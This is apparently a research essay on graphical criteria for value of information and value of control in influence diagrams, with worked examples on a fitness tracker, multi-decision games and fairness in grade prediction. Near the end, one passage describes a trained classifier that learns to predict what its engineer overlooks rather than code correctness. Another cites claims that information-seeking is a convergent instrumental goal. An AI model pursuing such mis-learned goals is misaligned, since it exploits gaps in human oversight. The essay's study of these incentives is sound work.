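Seeing the version has value only if it changes what the system should do with the reading, which happens when one version is usually right and the other usually wrong. For example, if a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, seeing the version raises expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6.

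Part of Meek's argument does carry over. If the criterion keeps X, then X changes how much better one decision is than another in some model and, by the same reasoning about polynomials, in almost all models. But changing the margin between two decisions does not always change which is best. Models in which X has positive value are still not rare. Attainable expected utility varies continuously with a model's parameters, so X also has value in every model close enough to the one supplied by the completeness proof.

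De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, come close to stating the point about regions, though not for influence diagrams. They prove that information has zero value exactly when some decision that was optimal beforehand remains optimal whatever the decision-maker learns. Their example has two possible states. One decision yields 3 in the first state and nothing in the second, a safe decision yields 2 in both, and a third yields nothing in the first and 2.5 in the second. The safe decision is best as long as the probability of the second state is between 1/3 and 4/5. If that probability starts at 1/2, a report that moves it to 0.4 or 0.6 is therefore worthless, while one that moves it to 0.1 or 0.9 is worth 0.475.

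Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved an "almost all" theorem for causal influence diagrams, but on a different question. The theorem covers models in which decisions affect utility directly, not through other variables. In almost all such models, someone who knows an optimal policy for each of a large family of changes to the environment can work out the causal graph upstream of utility. Richens and Everitt had to assume that the best policy differs between some environments, which excludes the starvation example.

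The cited example of a finely tuned exception works like the earlier risk model. X changes only the variance of utility, so expected utility stays the same. But the best policy would stay the same even without fine tuning, as it did in the bonus model.

### Direct control is almost always worth something

In the starvation example, the system gains nothing from controlling the firmware or the step count either, because it recommends 1 whatever the count is. Both variables affect fitness only through the decision, and again the value of controlling them stays at zero under small changes to the numbers.

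Activity also has a direct arrow to fitness. If half of all wearers are active, average fitness is 9, and making everyone active raises it to 10, so controlling activity is worth 1. That value would be zero only if everyone were already active or the numbers happened to match exactly. For example, active and inactive people could be equally fit at an intake of 1, or exercise could reduce the wearer's pleasure by exactly 2 units, cancelling the gain.

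Meek's method extends this to any variable X with a directed path to utility that avoids D. Suppose X's rule gives every value of X positive probability, whatever the values of its parents, and control of X is worth nothing. Then, under any deterministic optimal policy, expected utility must be the same whichever value we fix X at, since otherwise the decision-maker could gain by shifting probability towards a better value.

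This requirement is a polynomial equation. In the model from the completeness proof where X's value is copied along the path to utility, the equation fails for every policy because utility does not depend on the decision. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the set of models in which control of X has no value has zero volume.

People may still write models that belong to a set of zero volume, because they often build in certainties. In the original tracker model, for example, every tracker had the old firmware. Similarly, someone who enjoys sunshine and lives where it is always sunny has nothing to gain from controlling the weather, even though the path from weather to mood is direct.

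### Extra arrows and missing arrows

A negative verdict holds in every model with the given graph, so its reliability depends on the graph being correct. Suppose we add an arrow that does not end at the decision. Every model with the old graph is also a model with the new one, because the variable the arrow points to need not depend on its new parent. Any variable that could have value before still can, and others may too. The one exception applies to value of information but not to value of control. If the new arrow makes X a descendant of D, the value of observing X before the decision is no longer defined.

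Adding an information link changes what the decision-maker sees, so it can remove positive verdicts as well as add them. If the tracker system could observe activity, the step count and the firmware would both lose their value of information and value of control. For a system that sees no readings, the criterion rules out any value in observing the firmware, but adding a link from the step count to the decision reverses that verdict.

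A single arrow can change what the graph implies about gender in the university's grade predictor. The criterion rules out gender as a useful observation only because Everitt and colleagues assumed in 2021 that it has no effect on students' education or grades. Adding an arrow from gender to education would make gender a requisite observation. Adding one from gender to high school would instead admit value of control, by giving gender a directed path to accuracy, but gender would still not be requisite because high school is already an input to the predictor.

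Someone who wants to rely on negative verdicts should therefore draw every doubtful arrow except the information links, which have to be right, though the criteria will then rule out fewer variables. Leaving out a real arrow is more dangerous than adding an unnecessary one, but the harm is limited if the missing effect is very weak. Attainable expected utility varies continuously with the numbers, so a variable wrongly ruled out because of such an omission can have only a small value.

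### How large the value is

Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their results do not help compare the strength of different incentives. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 also multiplies every value of information and value of control by 1,000, but the graph stays the same.

The graph can give some indication of which variables are worth more to observe. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* formalizes the intuition that value generally rises as a variable gets closer to utility. The original tracker model follows this pattern along its chain. For a system with no other readings, activity is worth 0.5, the step count 0.4 and the distance estimate 0.24. But the paper also notes that distance alone does not determine which variable is worth more in a general influence diagram. A sign of activity that was as close to fitness as the step count, but right only 60% of the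 time, would be worth 0.1, less than the distance estimate, which is farther from fitness.

Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, studied how large the gain from extra information can be before the payoffs are specified. They use decision trees in which some decision points look the same to the decision-maker, and extra information lets it tell some of them apart. They define the value of information as the best expected payoff with the extra information divided by the best without it, using the non-negative payoffs that make this ratio largest.

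Their main theorem turns this ratio into a problem about networks:

1. Fix a strategy for the better-informed decision-maker and list the outcomes it can reach.
2. Join two outcomes with a line if the less-informed decision-maker has no strategy that could reach both, because they need different actions at points it cannot tell apart.
3. Give each outcome a weight, so that no set of outcomes without lines between them weighs more than 1 in total.

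The largest total weight that this allows is the network's fractional chromatic number, and the value of information is the highest such number over all the strategies in the first step. Each weight is a payoff multiplied by a probability. The better-informed decision-maker collects all the weights, while the other can collect only those in a set with no lines between its members.

Berker and colleagues illustrate this with a buyer who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one. Buying the good car and declining the bad one are different actions at points the buyer cannot tell apart, so a line joins these two outcomes. Each outcome can have weight 1, and the ratio is 2. An inspection can therefore double the buyer's expected payoff, but no more than that, whatever the cars are worth. The tracker model reaches the same limit, since the expected payoff of a system with no readings rises from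 0.5 to 1 when it learns the person's activity. If no strategy produces any lines, the ratio is 1 and the information has no value under any payoffs, much like a variable that a graphical criterion rules out.

Computing the ratio can be very hard. For a decision-maker who forgets nothing and would learn everything, the ratio is a whole number, but deciding whether it reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer of at least about 64% of the true value. The ratio can be computed efficiently if there is a fixed limit on how many decision points can look alike. If the extra information instead restores what the decision-maker had forgotten, the ratio can be a fraction such as 5/2, and the threshold problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer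 scientists believe to be harder still.

These results are about the payoffs that make information most valuable. Calculating a value in one fully specified model can be much easier. With a single decision, it is enough to find the best choice for each combination of observations, and ten yes-or-no observations give only 1,024 combinations.

### Where the graph comes from

Everitt and colleagues list the need to know the graph as a limitation in both papers. In 2019 they argued that people often know or can guess the rough structure of a problem even when they don't know the numbers, and that the criteria are simple enough to apply to several candidate graphs. In 2021 they added that many arrows follow from how the designers built the system and its objective. For example, a programmer knows that the distance estimate uses only the step count.

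Data can supply some of the rest. Meek describes algorithms that test which variables are independent and discard every graph that doesn't fit the results. They assume that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies, and they can't distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences. Choosing the wrong graph among these can give the wrong verdict on the value of control, as the reversed arrow in the tracker model showed. Meek also notes that the practical difficulty comes from near violations of the assumption about independences. A dependence too weak for the tests to detect leads to a missing arrow.

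In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026), Olav Vassend proposes a rule for drawing the arrows into utility nodes, starting from a causal graph of the other variables. Write

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

for what x adds to utility once y is given. Vassend's condition is that, given the direct effects of X, what X adds does not depend on any other variable except the causes of X. In the paper's main example, an antibiotic can relieve a patient's symptoms but can also cause an adverse reaction, which a certain risk factor makes more likely. Once we know whether the symptoms improved and whether the reaction occurred, the risk factor has no further bearing on what giving the drug adds.

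The condition applies only if the graph includes every effect shared by any two of its variables. If the modeller left out the adverse reaction, the risk factor would still matter to the value of the drug, but the graph would contain no path that accounts for this.

Under this condition, total utility is the sum of one term for each variable, u(X | direct effects of X). Vassend's algorithm creates a utility node for every variable whose term is not zero, and draws arrows to it from that variable and each of its direct effects. In the antibiotic example, the length of the hospital stay affects the patient's welfare, so the utility node for the stay has arrows from the length of the stay and the patient's welfare.

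The modeller still has to provide the causal graph and say which variables matter for their own sake, and the algorithm adds no information links. It can also draw arrows that a particular person's preferences don't require. Suppose the wearer of the tracker values exercise for its own sake. Dirty gym clothes are a direct effect of activity, so the algorithm draws an arrow from the clothes to the new utility node, and the graph now admits value of control for them. That verdict is correct for a wearer whose pleasure in exercise depends on how much laundry it makes, but a wearer who doesn't mind the laundry would gain nothing from controlling the clothes.

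## Problems with more than one decision

An influence diagram can contain several decisions, each with its own observations. A policy then has one rule for each decision, and how much one decision matters can depend on the others. Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens only if both digits are 9. Someone who sets the first digit to 8 gains nothing from setting the second correctly. The value of information of X for a decision D is therefore found by comparing the best policies for all the decisions together, with and without the link X → D.

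Early work usually assumed that the decision-maker remembers every earlier decision and everything observed when making it. Chris van Merwijk, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt drop this assumption in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*. In their diagrams, the decision-maker remembers something at a later decision only if an arrow runs from it to that decision, so the diagrams can also represent people who forget, like the pig breeder who keeps no records.

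### Removing links repeatedly

With several decisions, removing one link can make another nonrequisite. Suppose the tracker system sees the step count and writes a draft recommendation. It then sees the count and the draft, and issues a final recommendation. Only the final recommendation affects fitness.

At first, the count is requisite for the draft, because the count is d-connected to fitness and the draft can affect fitness through the final recommendation. The draft is nonrequisite for the final recommendation, because the count is already available for that decision. Once we remove the link from the draft to the final recommendation, no utility is downstream of the draft, so the link from the count to the draft becomes nonrequisite too. We therefore have to repeat the test until every remaining link is requisite.

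The order in which nonrequisite links are removed doesn't matter, because a nonrequisite link stays nonrequisite when others are removed. Van Merwijk and colleagues credit Nilsson and Lauritzen with proving in 2000 that every order leads to the same minimal reduction.

The repeated test is sound. If we take an optimal policy and fix the rules of all decisions except D, those other decisions behave like chance nodes. The one-decision proof then shows that we can remove a nonrequisite observation from D without any loss. The same argument applies to each later removal.

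### Solubility

Completeness is harder to prove, and van Merwijk and colleagues prove it only for soluble graphs. In a soluble graph, we can order the decisions so that we can optimize each one without knowing the rules used for the earlier ones.

D-separation can be used to check whether a graph is soluble once every decision has an extra parent, a rule node, that represents its decision rule. The graph is soluble if the decisions can be ordered so that, for every decision D, the rule nodes of earlier decisions are d-separated from the utilities downstream of D, given D and its observations.

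A graph with one decision is always soluble. So is any graph in which the decision-maker forgets nothing, because someone who remembers what they saw and what they did doesn't also need to know the rule they used to choose. A graph with forgetting is still soluble if the forgotten information no longer matters.

In one example of an insoluble graph, there are two decisions, and neither sees the other. The utility is 2 if both are 1, 1 if both are 0, and 0 if they differ. The best choice for each decision depends on the rule that the other follows, so neither can be optimized first. If both rules are "always 0", changing either one alone can only lower the utility, although changing both to "always 1" would raise it from 1 to 2.

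Adding a link from the first decision to the second makes the graph soluble. The second decision should match the first, whatever its value, and given that rule, the first should be 1. Solving the last decision first is called backward induction.

Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that when a soluble graph has a link X → D from a chance variable to a decision, X has positive value of information for D in some model with that graph if and only if the link survives repeated removal. The only earlier attempt at a completeness proof for several decisions, by Nielsen and Jensen, had the gap described above.

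For a hidden variable, the graph must also be soluble after the link is added. For example, someone might design an experiment, forget the design, and later take an action. The graph is soluble if they never see the result. Adding a link that lets them see it makes the graph insoluble, because what they should infer from the result depends on the rule by which they chose the design, and the theorem no longer applies.

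Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the test to a model in which a human suggests an action to an AI system at every step, and the system sees only that suggestion before acting. No link is removable, so every suggestion can have value of information. This agrees with an earlier claim that such a system can learn about its reward from a human's orders.

### When a later decision can do the job

The one-decision construction, in which D has to match a hidden variable, can fail when D affects utility only through a later decision D'.

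We can see this in a game with two sealed envelopes, each containing a random bit. Decision D is which envelope to open. Decision D' is which envelope and bit to name, after seeing which envelope was opened and the bit inside. The result of a coin toss X, which affects the score, is known at both decisions. The link X → D remains after repeated removal.

The one-decision construction would use only the coin and the path D → D' → utility. The utility would be 1 if D' names the envelope that the coin indicates, regardless of the bits. D could observe the coin and D' could copy D, but D' can also observe the coin directly. The maximum utility is 1 whether or not D observes the coin, so the construction fails to give X any value for D.

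The remedy is to give D' a reason to depend on what D did. Suppose the game also awards 1 point if the named bit is in the named envelope. If D sees the coin, it opens the indicated envelope, D' reports the contents, and the score is always 2. If D doesn't see the coin, it opens the wrong envelope half the time. In those cases, D' does best by naming the indicated envelope and guessing its bit, for an expected score of 1.5. The expected score without seeing the coin is therefore 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so seeing it is worth 0.25 to D.

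Carey and colleagues describe this construction using bits and their positions in a string. The extra reward works because the decision-maker at D' can be sure of only one bit, the one that the choice at D revealed.

### Trees of systems and graph homomorphisms

Van Merwijk and colleagues call the control, information and observation paths from the one-decision proof a "system". If one of these paths enters another decision through an information link, that decision needs its own system to make it pass the information on. The new system may run through more decisions, which need systems too. The result is a tree of systems with the link X → D at its root.

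The proof solves the tree by backward induction. The last decision must copy its observation to get the full score. Given that it does, the decision before it must do the same, and so on until D must copy X. This argument needs solubility, because without it the best rule for a later decision could depend on the rules of earlier ones.

Different systems may share nodes, which would then have several roles. To separate these roles, van Merwijk and colleagues first build a larger graph in which such a node has a copy for each role. They also remove arrows that no system needs, except for information links. A map called a homomorphism sends each copy back to the original node.

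The map turns any model on the larger graph into a model on the original one. The value of an original node combines the values of all its copies, and the value of an original utility node is the sum of its copies' values. For this to preserve value of information, decisions must have the same information in both models. The map must therefore preserve node types and the arrows between nodes, and every copy of a decision must have access to all the information available to the original. Copies of the same decision must also be linked, because they are a single choice in the original graph.

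Policies in the two models then correspond one to one. If X has value in the larger graph, where the systems are easy to analyse separately, it also has value in the original.

### Remembering one's own decision

The theorem does not cover links from one decision to another. In the graph with the arrows D → D' → U and D → U, D is requisite for D' because the arrow D → U connects it directly to utility. Yet remembering D has no value in any model with this graph, because the decision-maker can choose the best pair of values in advance and then set D' without observing D. In the matching game above, both decisions can always be 1, which gives the maximum of 2 whether or not the first is observed before the second is made.

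Remembering a decision can have value if the decision carries information that is no longer available otherwise. In a 2024 example by Carey and colleagues, the agent observes a fair coin before choosing D, and observes D but not the coin before choosing D'. Utility is 1 if D' matches the coin and 0 otherwise. The agent can make D copy the coin and D' copy D, which gives an expected utility of 1. If the agent can't observe D when choosing D', it has to guess, and the best expected utility is 0.5. Remembering D therefore has a value of 0.5, although D affects utility only through the information it provides for D'.

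This graph is insoluble because what can be inferred about the coin from D depends on the rule for D. If that rule did not use the coin's outcome, seeing D would be useless.

Suppose a later decision D' observes an earlier decision D, and the graph contains both a direct arrow D → U and a path D ← coin → U. Remembering D has no value in a model that rewards matching D' to D, but it does have value in a model that rewards matching D' to the coin. A completeness proof for remembered decisions therefore has to use a path that goes back from D to a variable observed when D was made.

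### A stronger test for insoluble graphs

Lee and Bareinboim gave a test in 2020 that does not require solubility and can rule out observations that repeated removal keeps. It relies on the fact that some optimal policy never randomizes. Under such a policy, a decision's observations determine the choice made, so the test treats a decision as known whenever all its observations are known.

In the graph D → D' → U, D → U, D has no observations, so it counts as known from the start, and being told its value adds nothing. The test therefore correctly rules out any value in remembering D.

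The test also finds observations that serve only to coordinate decisions. An example is the matching game in which neither decision observes the other, but both observe a coin that has no effect on utility. The coin is requisite for each decision because it may predict the other decision. But one side of the coin must lead to an expected utility at least as high as the other. Both decisions can always use the choices for that side, so neither needs to observe the coin.

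More generally, an agent may keep some observations and replace the others with imagined values, and the best imagined values can depend on the observations kept. Lee and Bareinboim's conditions ensure that the agent can work out the imagined values needed at every decision, and that acting on them cannot lower expected utility.

One of these conditions is that the decision rules must be d-separated from utility given the decisions and the remaining observations. The coin and note example violates this condition. Suppose D' is 1. If D copies the coin and the rule for D' is to copy D, the coin must be 1. If the rule for D' is "always 1", D' reveals nothing about the coin. Replacing D with an imagined value would lose real information, so the test does not rule out D.

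### A partial converse

The test is sound, but it may keep observations that never have value. In 2024, Carey and colleagues proved that the condition on rules is necessary in a wide class of graphs. Every observation in a graph, including any remembered decision, has positive value in some model if:

- every decision can affect utility;
- every observation is requisite;
- for every observation, the rule of the decision that sees it is d-connected to utility even when all the other observations and all the decisions apart from that observation are known, along with any decisions they determine.

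The assumptions cover every observation, not only the one of interest, because the proof is recursive. To show that one observation can have value, the proof may need later decisions to pass information on, as in the envelope game.

Insoluble graphs also create a difficulty because another decision may observe X and reveal it through its choice. Carey and colleagues prevent this by limiting how much information that choice can convey. Suppose a coin determines which of the two envelopes is opened. An earlier decision observes the coin and the revealed bit, and its choice is a one-bit note for a later decision. The later decision observes the coin and the note, and the payoff is 1 if it names an envelope together with its correct bit.

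The later decision can always succeed because the coin identifies the envelope and the note gives the bit. Without the coin, it succeeds with probability at most 0.75, because one bit can't convey both the envelope and its contents. Seeing the coin is therefore worth 0.25.

Limiting single decisions is not always enough. In one model that Carey and colleagues tried, two other decisions can jointly encode the observation. At a later decision where both are visible, the agent can recover the observation by checking whether they differ, and so get the maximum utility of 11 without observing it directly. This does not show that the observation is worthless in every model with the same graph, but Carey and colleagues found no general way to prevent such encoding. They left open whether Lee and Bareinboim's test is complete.

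### Value of control

These theorems all concern value of information. Van Merwijk and colleagues listed value of control with several decisions as future work. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes the existing criteria for value of information and value of control as results for single-agent models, and calls the extension to several agents an important next step. Carey's 2024 thesis extends other incentive concepts to several decisions, but not value of control.

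The one-decision criterion remains sound for problems with more than one decision. An intervention on X leaves the graph unchanged, so repeated removal deletes the same links before and after the intervention. The rest of the one-decision proof then applies without changes.

Completeness fails for insoluble graphs. In the coordinating coin example, the path coin → D → utility remains after repeated removal, but controlling the coin is worthless in every model with that graph, because both decisions can already act as if it had landed on the better side. Van Merwijk and colleagues left the question of completeness for soluble graphs to future work.

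Taking over a variable can do harm when the decision-maker can't reproduce the variable's old rule, which may respond to hidden parents. A soft intervention can keep that rule, but Lee and Bareinboim study a more limited kind of control, in which the variable becomes a decision that depends only on what the decision-maker can see.

In their example, the reward is 1 if a visible coin C shows 1 or if a variable X₂ matches a hidden coin, and 0 otherwise. Left alone, X₂ matches the hidden coin whenever another variable, X₁, equals C, which happens 80% of the time. The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. A decision-maker who takes over X₁ and sets it equal to C raises this to 1. Taking over X₂ as well lowers it to 0.75, because X₂ can no longer follow the hidden coin.

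## Wanting to know: how well value of information captures it

If observing X has positive value for an agent, it seems natural to say that the agent wants to know X. The term "observation incentive", which Everitt and colleagues used in 2019, encourages this reading. But value of information is only a difference between two optimal expected utilities, and four premises are needed to get from that number to a want:

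1. The agent chooses optimally for the utility in the diagram.
2. The agent believes the model.
3. Observing X costs nothing and changes nothing except what the agent knows.
4. To want to know something is to stand to gain from knowing it.

If all four premises hold and X has positive value of information, the agent expects to do better if it knows X, and so wants to know it, though each premise can fail.

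### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it acts. He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why we should prefer a probability estimate that uses more evidence to one that uses less, when both may be correctly calculated. For example, someone betting on a horse can estimate its chances from the fact that a champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others.

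Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof. Write P(e) for the probability that the observation has result e, and U(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given that result. The agent can expect

- without looking: the maximum over a of Σ P(e) U(a | e);
- after looking: Σ P(e) × the maximum over a of U(a | e).

An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each result instead of one act for all of them, so its expected utility is never lower than without looking. If the tracker system has no readings, either recommendation has expected utility 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, averaged over the two possible step counts. If the system sees the count first, its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9.

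Looking brings no strict gain if one act is among the best after every result, even if other acts sometimes tie with it. Torsell slightly overstates when there is a gain, saying that looking brings a strict gain unless the same set of acts is best after every result. Torsell also describes earlier versions of the theorem by Frank Ramsey (in an unpublished note), Janina Hosiasson (1931) and Leonard Savage (1954).

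The theorem needs almost no proof in an influence diagram, because a policy can ignore any observation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the same reasoning to support the claim that acquiring information is a convergent instrumental goal, one useful for a wide range of final goals. But the reasoning shows only that free information does no harm. An agent may still be indifferent to it, just as the tracker system is indifferent to the distance estimate.

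### Costs and side effects

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* acknowledges that information is almost never free. An agent should make an observation only if its value exceeds the utility lost in making it, and the graph doesn't show either amount. In the tracker model, the step count is worth 0.16, so if reading it drained the battery enough to lower utility by 0.2, the system would do better without it.

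Learning something can also affect utility directly. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who could first read a summary that names the villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 with its suspense and 3 without it, while the biography is worth 6. Without the summary, the reader chooses the novel and gets 10. After reading it, the reader chooses the biography and gets only 6.

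The definition of value of information leaves out this loss. To calculate the value, we add an arrow from the villain's identity to the choice of book and keep every other rule the same, including the rule for enjoyment. The villain's identity doesn't affect which book is better, so the calculated value is zero, even though finding out lowers the reader's enjoyment by 4. To represent the loss, we would have to make reading the summary a decision with its own effect on enjoyment.

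In another of Schwarz's examples, an agent may check whether it is raining before choosing between two boxes. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to check, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If not, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks both predictions equally likely. Without checking, it takes the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If it checks, it becomes confident that the predictor expected this and takes the black box. Checking can't change what is in the boxes, so before the agent checks, the expected payoff of checking and then taking the black box is only $0.50. Checking is evidence about what the boxes contain, even though the weather is irrelevant. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists independence between acts and states among the conditions for Good's theorem.

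Other people can also react to what an agent learns. A poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards gains nothing if the opponent notices and stops betting. Good's theorem is about a single agent whose surroundings do not react to what it knows.

### The agent's own model

Friedl and colleagues distinguish a model of the true environment from the agent's subjective model, which may be wrong. What an agent wants depends on the subjective model, while what it actually gains depends on the true one.

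Suppose the tracker system wrongly believes that the distance estimate comes from a GPS sensor, independently of the step count, and matches activity with probability 0.95. It would expect to gain 0.05 from seeing the estimate, because it would follow the estimate whenever the two readings disagreed. Following the estimate would actually lower the system's expected utility from 0.9 to 0.74.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which concerns expectations under the agent's own probabilities. But it means that someone predicting what an agent wants to know should apply the graphical criterion to the graph the agent believes. The true graph shows what could help an agent that understood its situation.

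### Optimality as a limiting case

Everitt and colleagues conceded in 2019 that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption. But they argued that rational behaviour is a limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent, so it is a clue to what an agent strives towards. This argument is most convincing when the value of information is large, because an agent could be very good at its task and still neglect an observation worth almost nothing.

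Limits on computation cause a different problem. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) considers a safe that contains a secret worth $1 million. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination seems valuable, and the usual definition of value of information gives this result once the model includes computation.

If the model leaves out computation, even a conclusion from the graph that an observation has no value can be wrong for a real agent. Suppose an agent sees a very large number and has to name one of its prime factors. A list of the factors is nonrequisite because the number already determines them. An ideal agent would gain nothing from the list, but a real agent might need it to do the task.

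The limiting-case reply is weakest for trained systems, because training can make a system capable without giving it the intended goal. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns from a human engineer's labels to classify code as correct or incorrect. If the training labels are all right, the system could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both goals lead to the same behaviour until the system meets a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. A system that aims to predict correctness would gain from information about such bugs, whereas one that aims to predict the engineer's answer would gain from information about what the engineer overlooks.

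Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce a system with the wrong goal if two substantially different goals have the same optimal policies throughout training and the training method doesn't favor any capable system over another. Although the theorem doesn't show how often this happens, it shows that greater capability is not enough to justify the first premise, because a system can approach the optimum for a goal that its designers never wrote into the diagram.

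### Using, inferring and seeking

The fourth premise leaves out curiosity. Someone halfway through a crime novel may badly want to know who did it, even though no decision depends on the answer. Value of information captures this desire only if the utility includes the satisfaction of knowing.

Even for an agent without curiosity, "wants to know X" can mean several things. Everitt and colleagues say that if the agent already observes X, an observation incentive means its optimal decision may depend on X. If X is hidden, the agent might infer it from a proxy, as the tracker system partly infers activity from the step count. If the diagram is only an approximation, the agent might also find a way to observe X directly, like a company that orders an extra market analysis before deciding.

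Positive value of information implies only the claim about use. If losing an observation lowers the maximum expected utility, every optimal policy must use that observation.

Positive value of information does not imply that the system can infer the variable from a proxy. When half the trackers reversed the step count, the firmware version was worth 0.5 to the system, but the count alone gave no clue to the version. If the step count always equals activity, however, the system can infer activity with certainty, so observing activity directly is worth nothing. Value of information measures what the agent would gain beyond what it can already infer, so it tends to fall as the proxy improves.

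A positive value of information also doesn't imply that the agent will seek access to X. The agent would need an action that reveals X, and the only decision in the tracker diagram is the calorie intake. A positive value is still a useful warning, because it shows that the agent would have a reason to observe X if it gained a way to do so.

### The pilot with broken sensors

Carey and colleagues raised a related objection in 2020. A pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken cannot learn the altitude, yet altitude has positive value of information because the pilot would gain from knowing it. They concluded that observation incentives overstate the incentives that shape an agent's policy.

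In the everyday sense, this pilot surely wants to know the altitude. Value of information captures that want, but it is a poor guide to behaviour, because a pilot with no other clues to the altitude will fly the same way whether the plane is high or low.

Carey and colleagues therefore introduced response incentives, which the 2021 completeness proof later used. In the definition, all the randomness in the model comes from background variables, so a setting ε of those variables fixes every outcome once the agent has a policy. D(ε) is the decision in that setting, and Dₓ(ε) is the decision in the same setting when an intervention fixes X at x. A policy responds to X if Dₓ(ε) differs from D(ε) for some x and some ε. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

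Everitt and colleagues showed in 2021 that a graph with one decision, D, admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D. Without such a path, X cannot affect any requisite observation. Some optimal policy uses only requisite observations, so that policy does not respond to X. If there is a path, a version of the sign construction from the completeness proofs gives a model in which every optimal policy responds to X. The broken sensors remove the path from altitude to the pilot's decision, so there is no response incentive on altitude.

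However, a response incentive doesn't imply a want. In the original tracker model, observing the firmware has no value because every tracker has the old version. Installing the new version would still correct the step count on the one day in ten when it is wrong, and the corrected count would change the recommendation. So every optimal policy responds to the firmware, even if the system has no concept of firmware.

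### Predicting grades

The university's grade predictor shows how far the two notions can diverge. Its inputs include a student's high school and gender but not race, which affects the grade only through the school.

Everitt and colleagues compare this design with one that hides the school from the predictor. They give no numbers, so suppose that race and school are each 0 or 1 and match with probability 0.8, and that a pass-or-fail grade matches the school with probability 0.9. Both races are equally common, and gender is again irrelevant to the grade.

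| | School observed | School hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy without seeing race | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Best accuracy when also seeing race | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Value of information of race | 0 | 0.24 |
| Does race have a response incentive? | yes | no |

When the school is available to the predictor, race adds no information about the grade. But an optimal prediction has to depend on the school, so changing a student's race can change the school and therefore the prediction. When the school is hidden, knowing race would help predict the grade, but race no longer has any path to the prediction.

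Everitt and colleagues recommend hiding the school to remove the response incentive. In this model, hiding it lowers the university's accuracy by 0.4. Hiding the school also gives race positive value of information, which they treat as a warning. If the remaining inputs correlated with race in a way the designers had not expected, the predictor would use them.

Good's theorem gives no reason to withhold race, since seeing it can't make an optimal predictor less accurate. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz discusses the apparent conflict between using all one's evidence and political demands against discrimination, with an applicant's sex as an example. A university that accepts those demands has to impose them as a constraint or include them in the utility, because maximizing accuracy alone won't enforce them.

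### Counterfactual fairness

A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A if changing A would leave the probability of each decision the same, given what the decision-maker saw and the person's actual attribute. In symbols,

P(Dₐ′ = d | pa, a) = P(D = d | pa, a)

for every decision d, every alternative value a′, and all observations pa and attribute values a that can occur together. Everitt and colleagues' theorem is that every optimal policy violates this condition if and only if A has a response incentive.

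If A has no response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its decision when A changes, and that policy is fair.

For the converse, suppose some optimal policy is fair. It might still respond to A. For example, a policy could toss a coin and predict a pass for men and a fail for women on heads, and the reverse on tails. Both genders have the same chance of a predicted pass, so the policy is fair, but changing a student's gender changes the prediction for any given toss. Everitt and colleagues remove the randomness by always choosing the first decision, in some fixed order, among those the fair policy might make after the same observations. The new policy is still optimal, and they argue that it no longer responds to A.

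This last step needs a condition that the theorem omits: each value of the attribute must be possible whatever the values of its causes. The proof works with this condition, but the step can fail without it. Suppose every student has A = 0 and attends school X, Y or Z. Students from Y always fail, those from Z always pass, and those from X are equally likely to do either. If A were 1, the students from X would have gone to Y or Z with equal probability. A policy that tosses a coin for students from X is then optimal and counterfactually fair, because they would have the same even chance of being predicted to pass if A were 1. Yet every optimal policy responds to A, since whatever it predicts for a student from X, that student might have gone to the school where it must predict the opposite if A had been 1.

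The theorem distinguishes possible unfairness from unfairness that the objective requires. Gender and race both have a directed path to the predicted grade in the full graph, so a predictor could be unfair with respect to either. The minimal reduction keeps only the path from race.

Carey and colleagues suggested a narrower test in 2020, under which there is an incentive for unfairness only if the attribute has both an observation incentive and a response incentive. The grade predictor would pass this test under both designs, because race has only one of the two incentives in each. Race would have both if the school were an input to the predictor and race also affected education by another route, such as access to private tutoring. The school would then be informative partly as a proxy for race. Which test is better depends on whether one objects to any effect of race on the decision or only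 to decisions that benefit from inferring race.

### The Berkeley admissions case

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues used a dispute over 1970s admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, to argue for a test based on inference. The university had admitted a higher proportion of male than female applicants because women applied to more competitive departments. The causal graph has a path from gender through department choice to admission, but the path alone does not show whether the university discriminated.

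They therefore drew two influence diagrams. In each, a university sees the applicant's choice of department but not their gender. Both universities value student performance. One also tries to admit the right number of students to each department. The other secretly wants to change the balance of men and women, and uses department choice as a proxy for gender.

Gender affects admission by the same path in both diagrams, so both allow a response incentive on gender. The first university has nothing to learn from gender once it knows the department, so its diagram does not allow value of information for gender. The second diagram does, because it has a direct arrow from gender to utility. Everitt and colleagues argue that the second university may therefore be guilty of disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a sensitive attribute.

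This test should rely on the graph rather than on the value calculated in a particular model. Suppose all the women applied to one department and all the men to another. The second university could then infer every applicant's gender from their department, so observing gender directly would be worth nothing. A calculation would find no observation incentive, even though department is a perfect proxy for gender in this case. The graph would still allow for an incentive, because its arrows don't show that the proxy is perfect.

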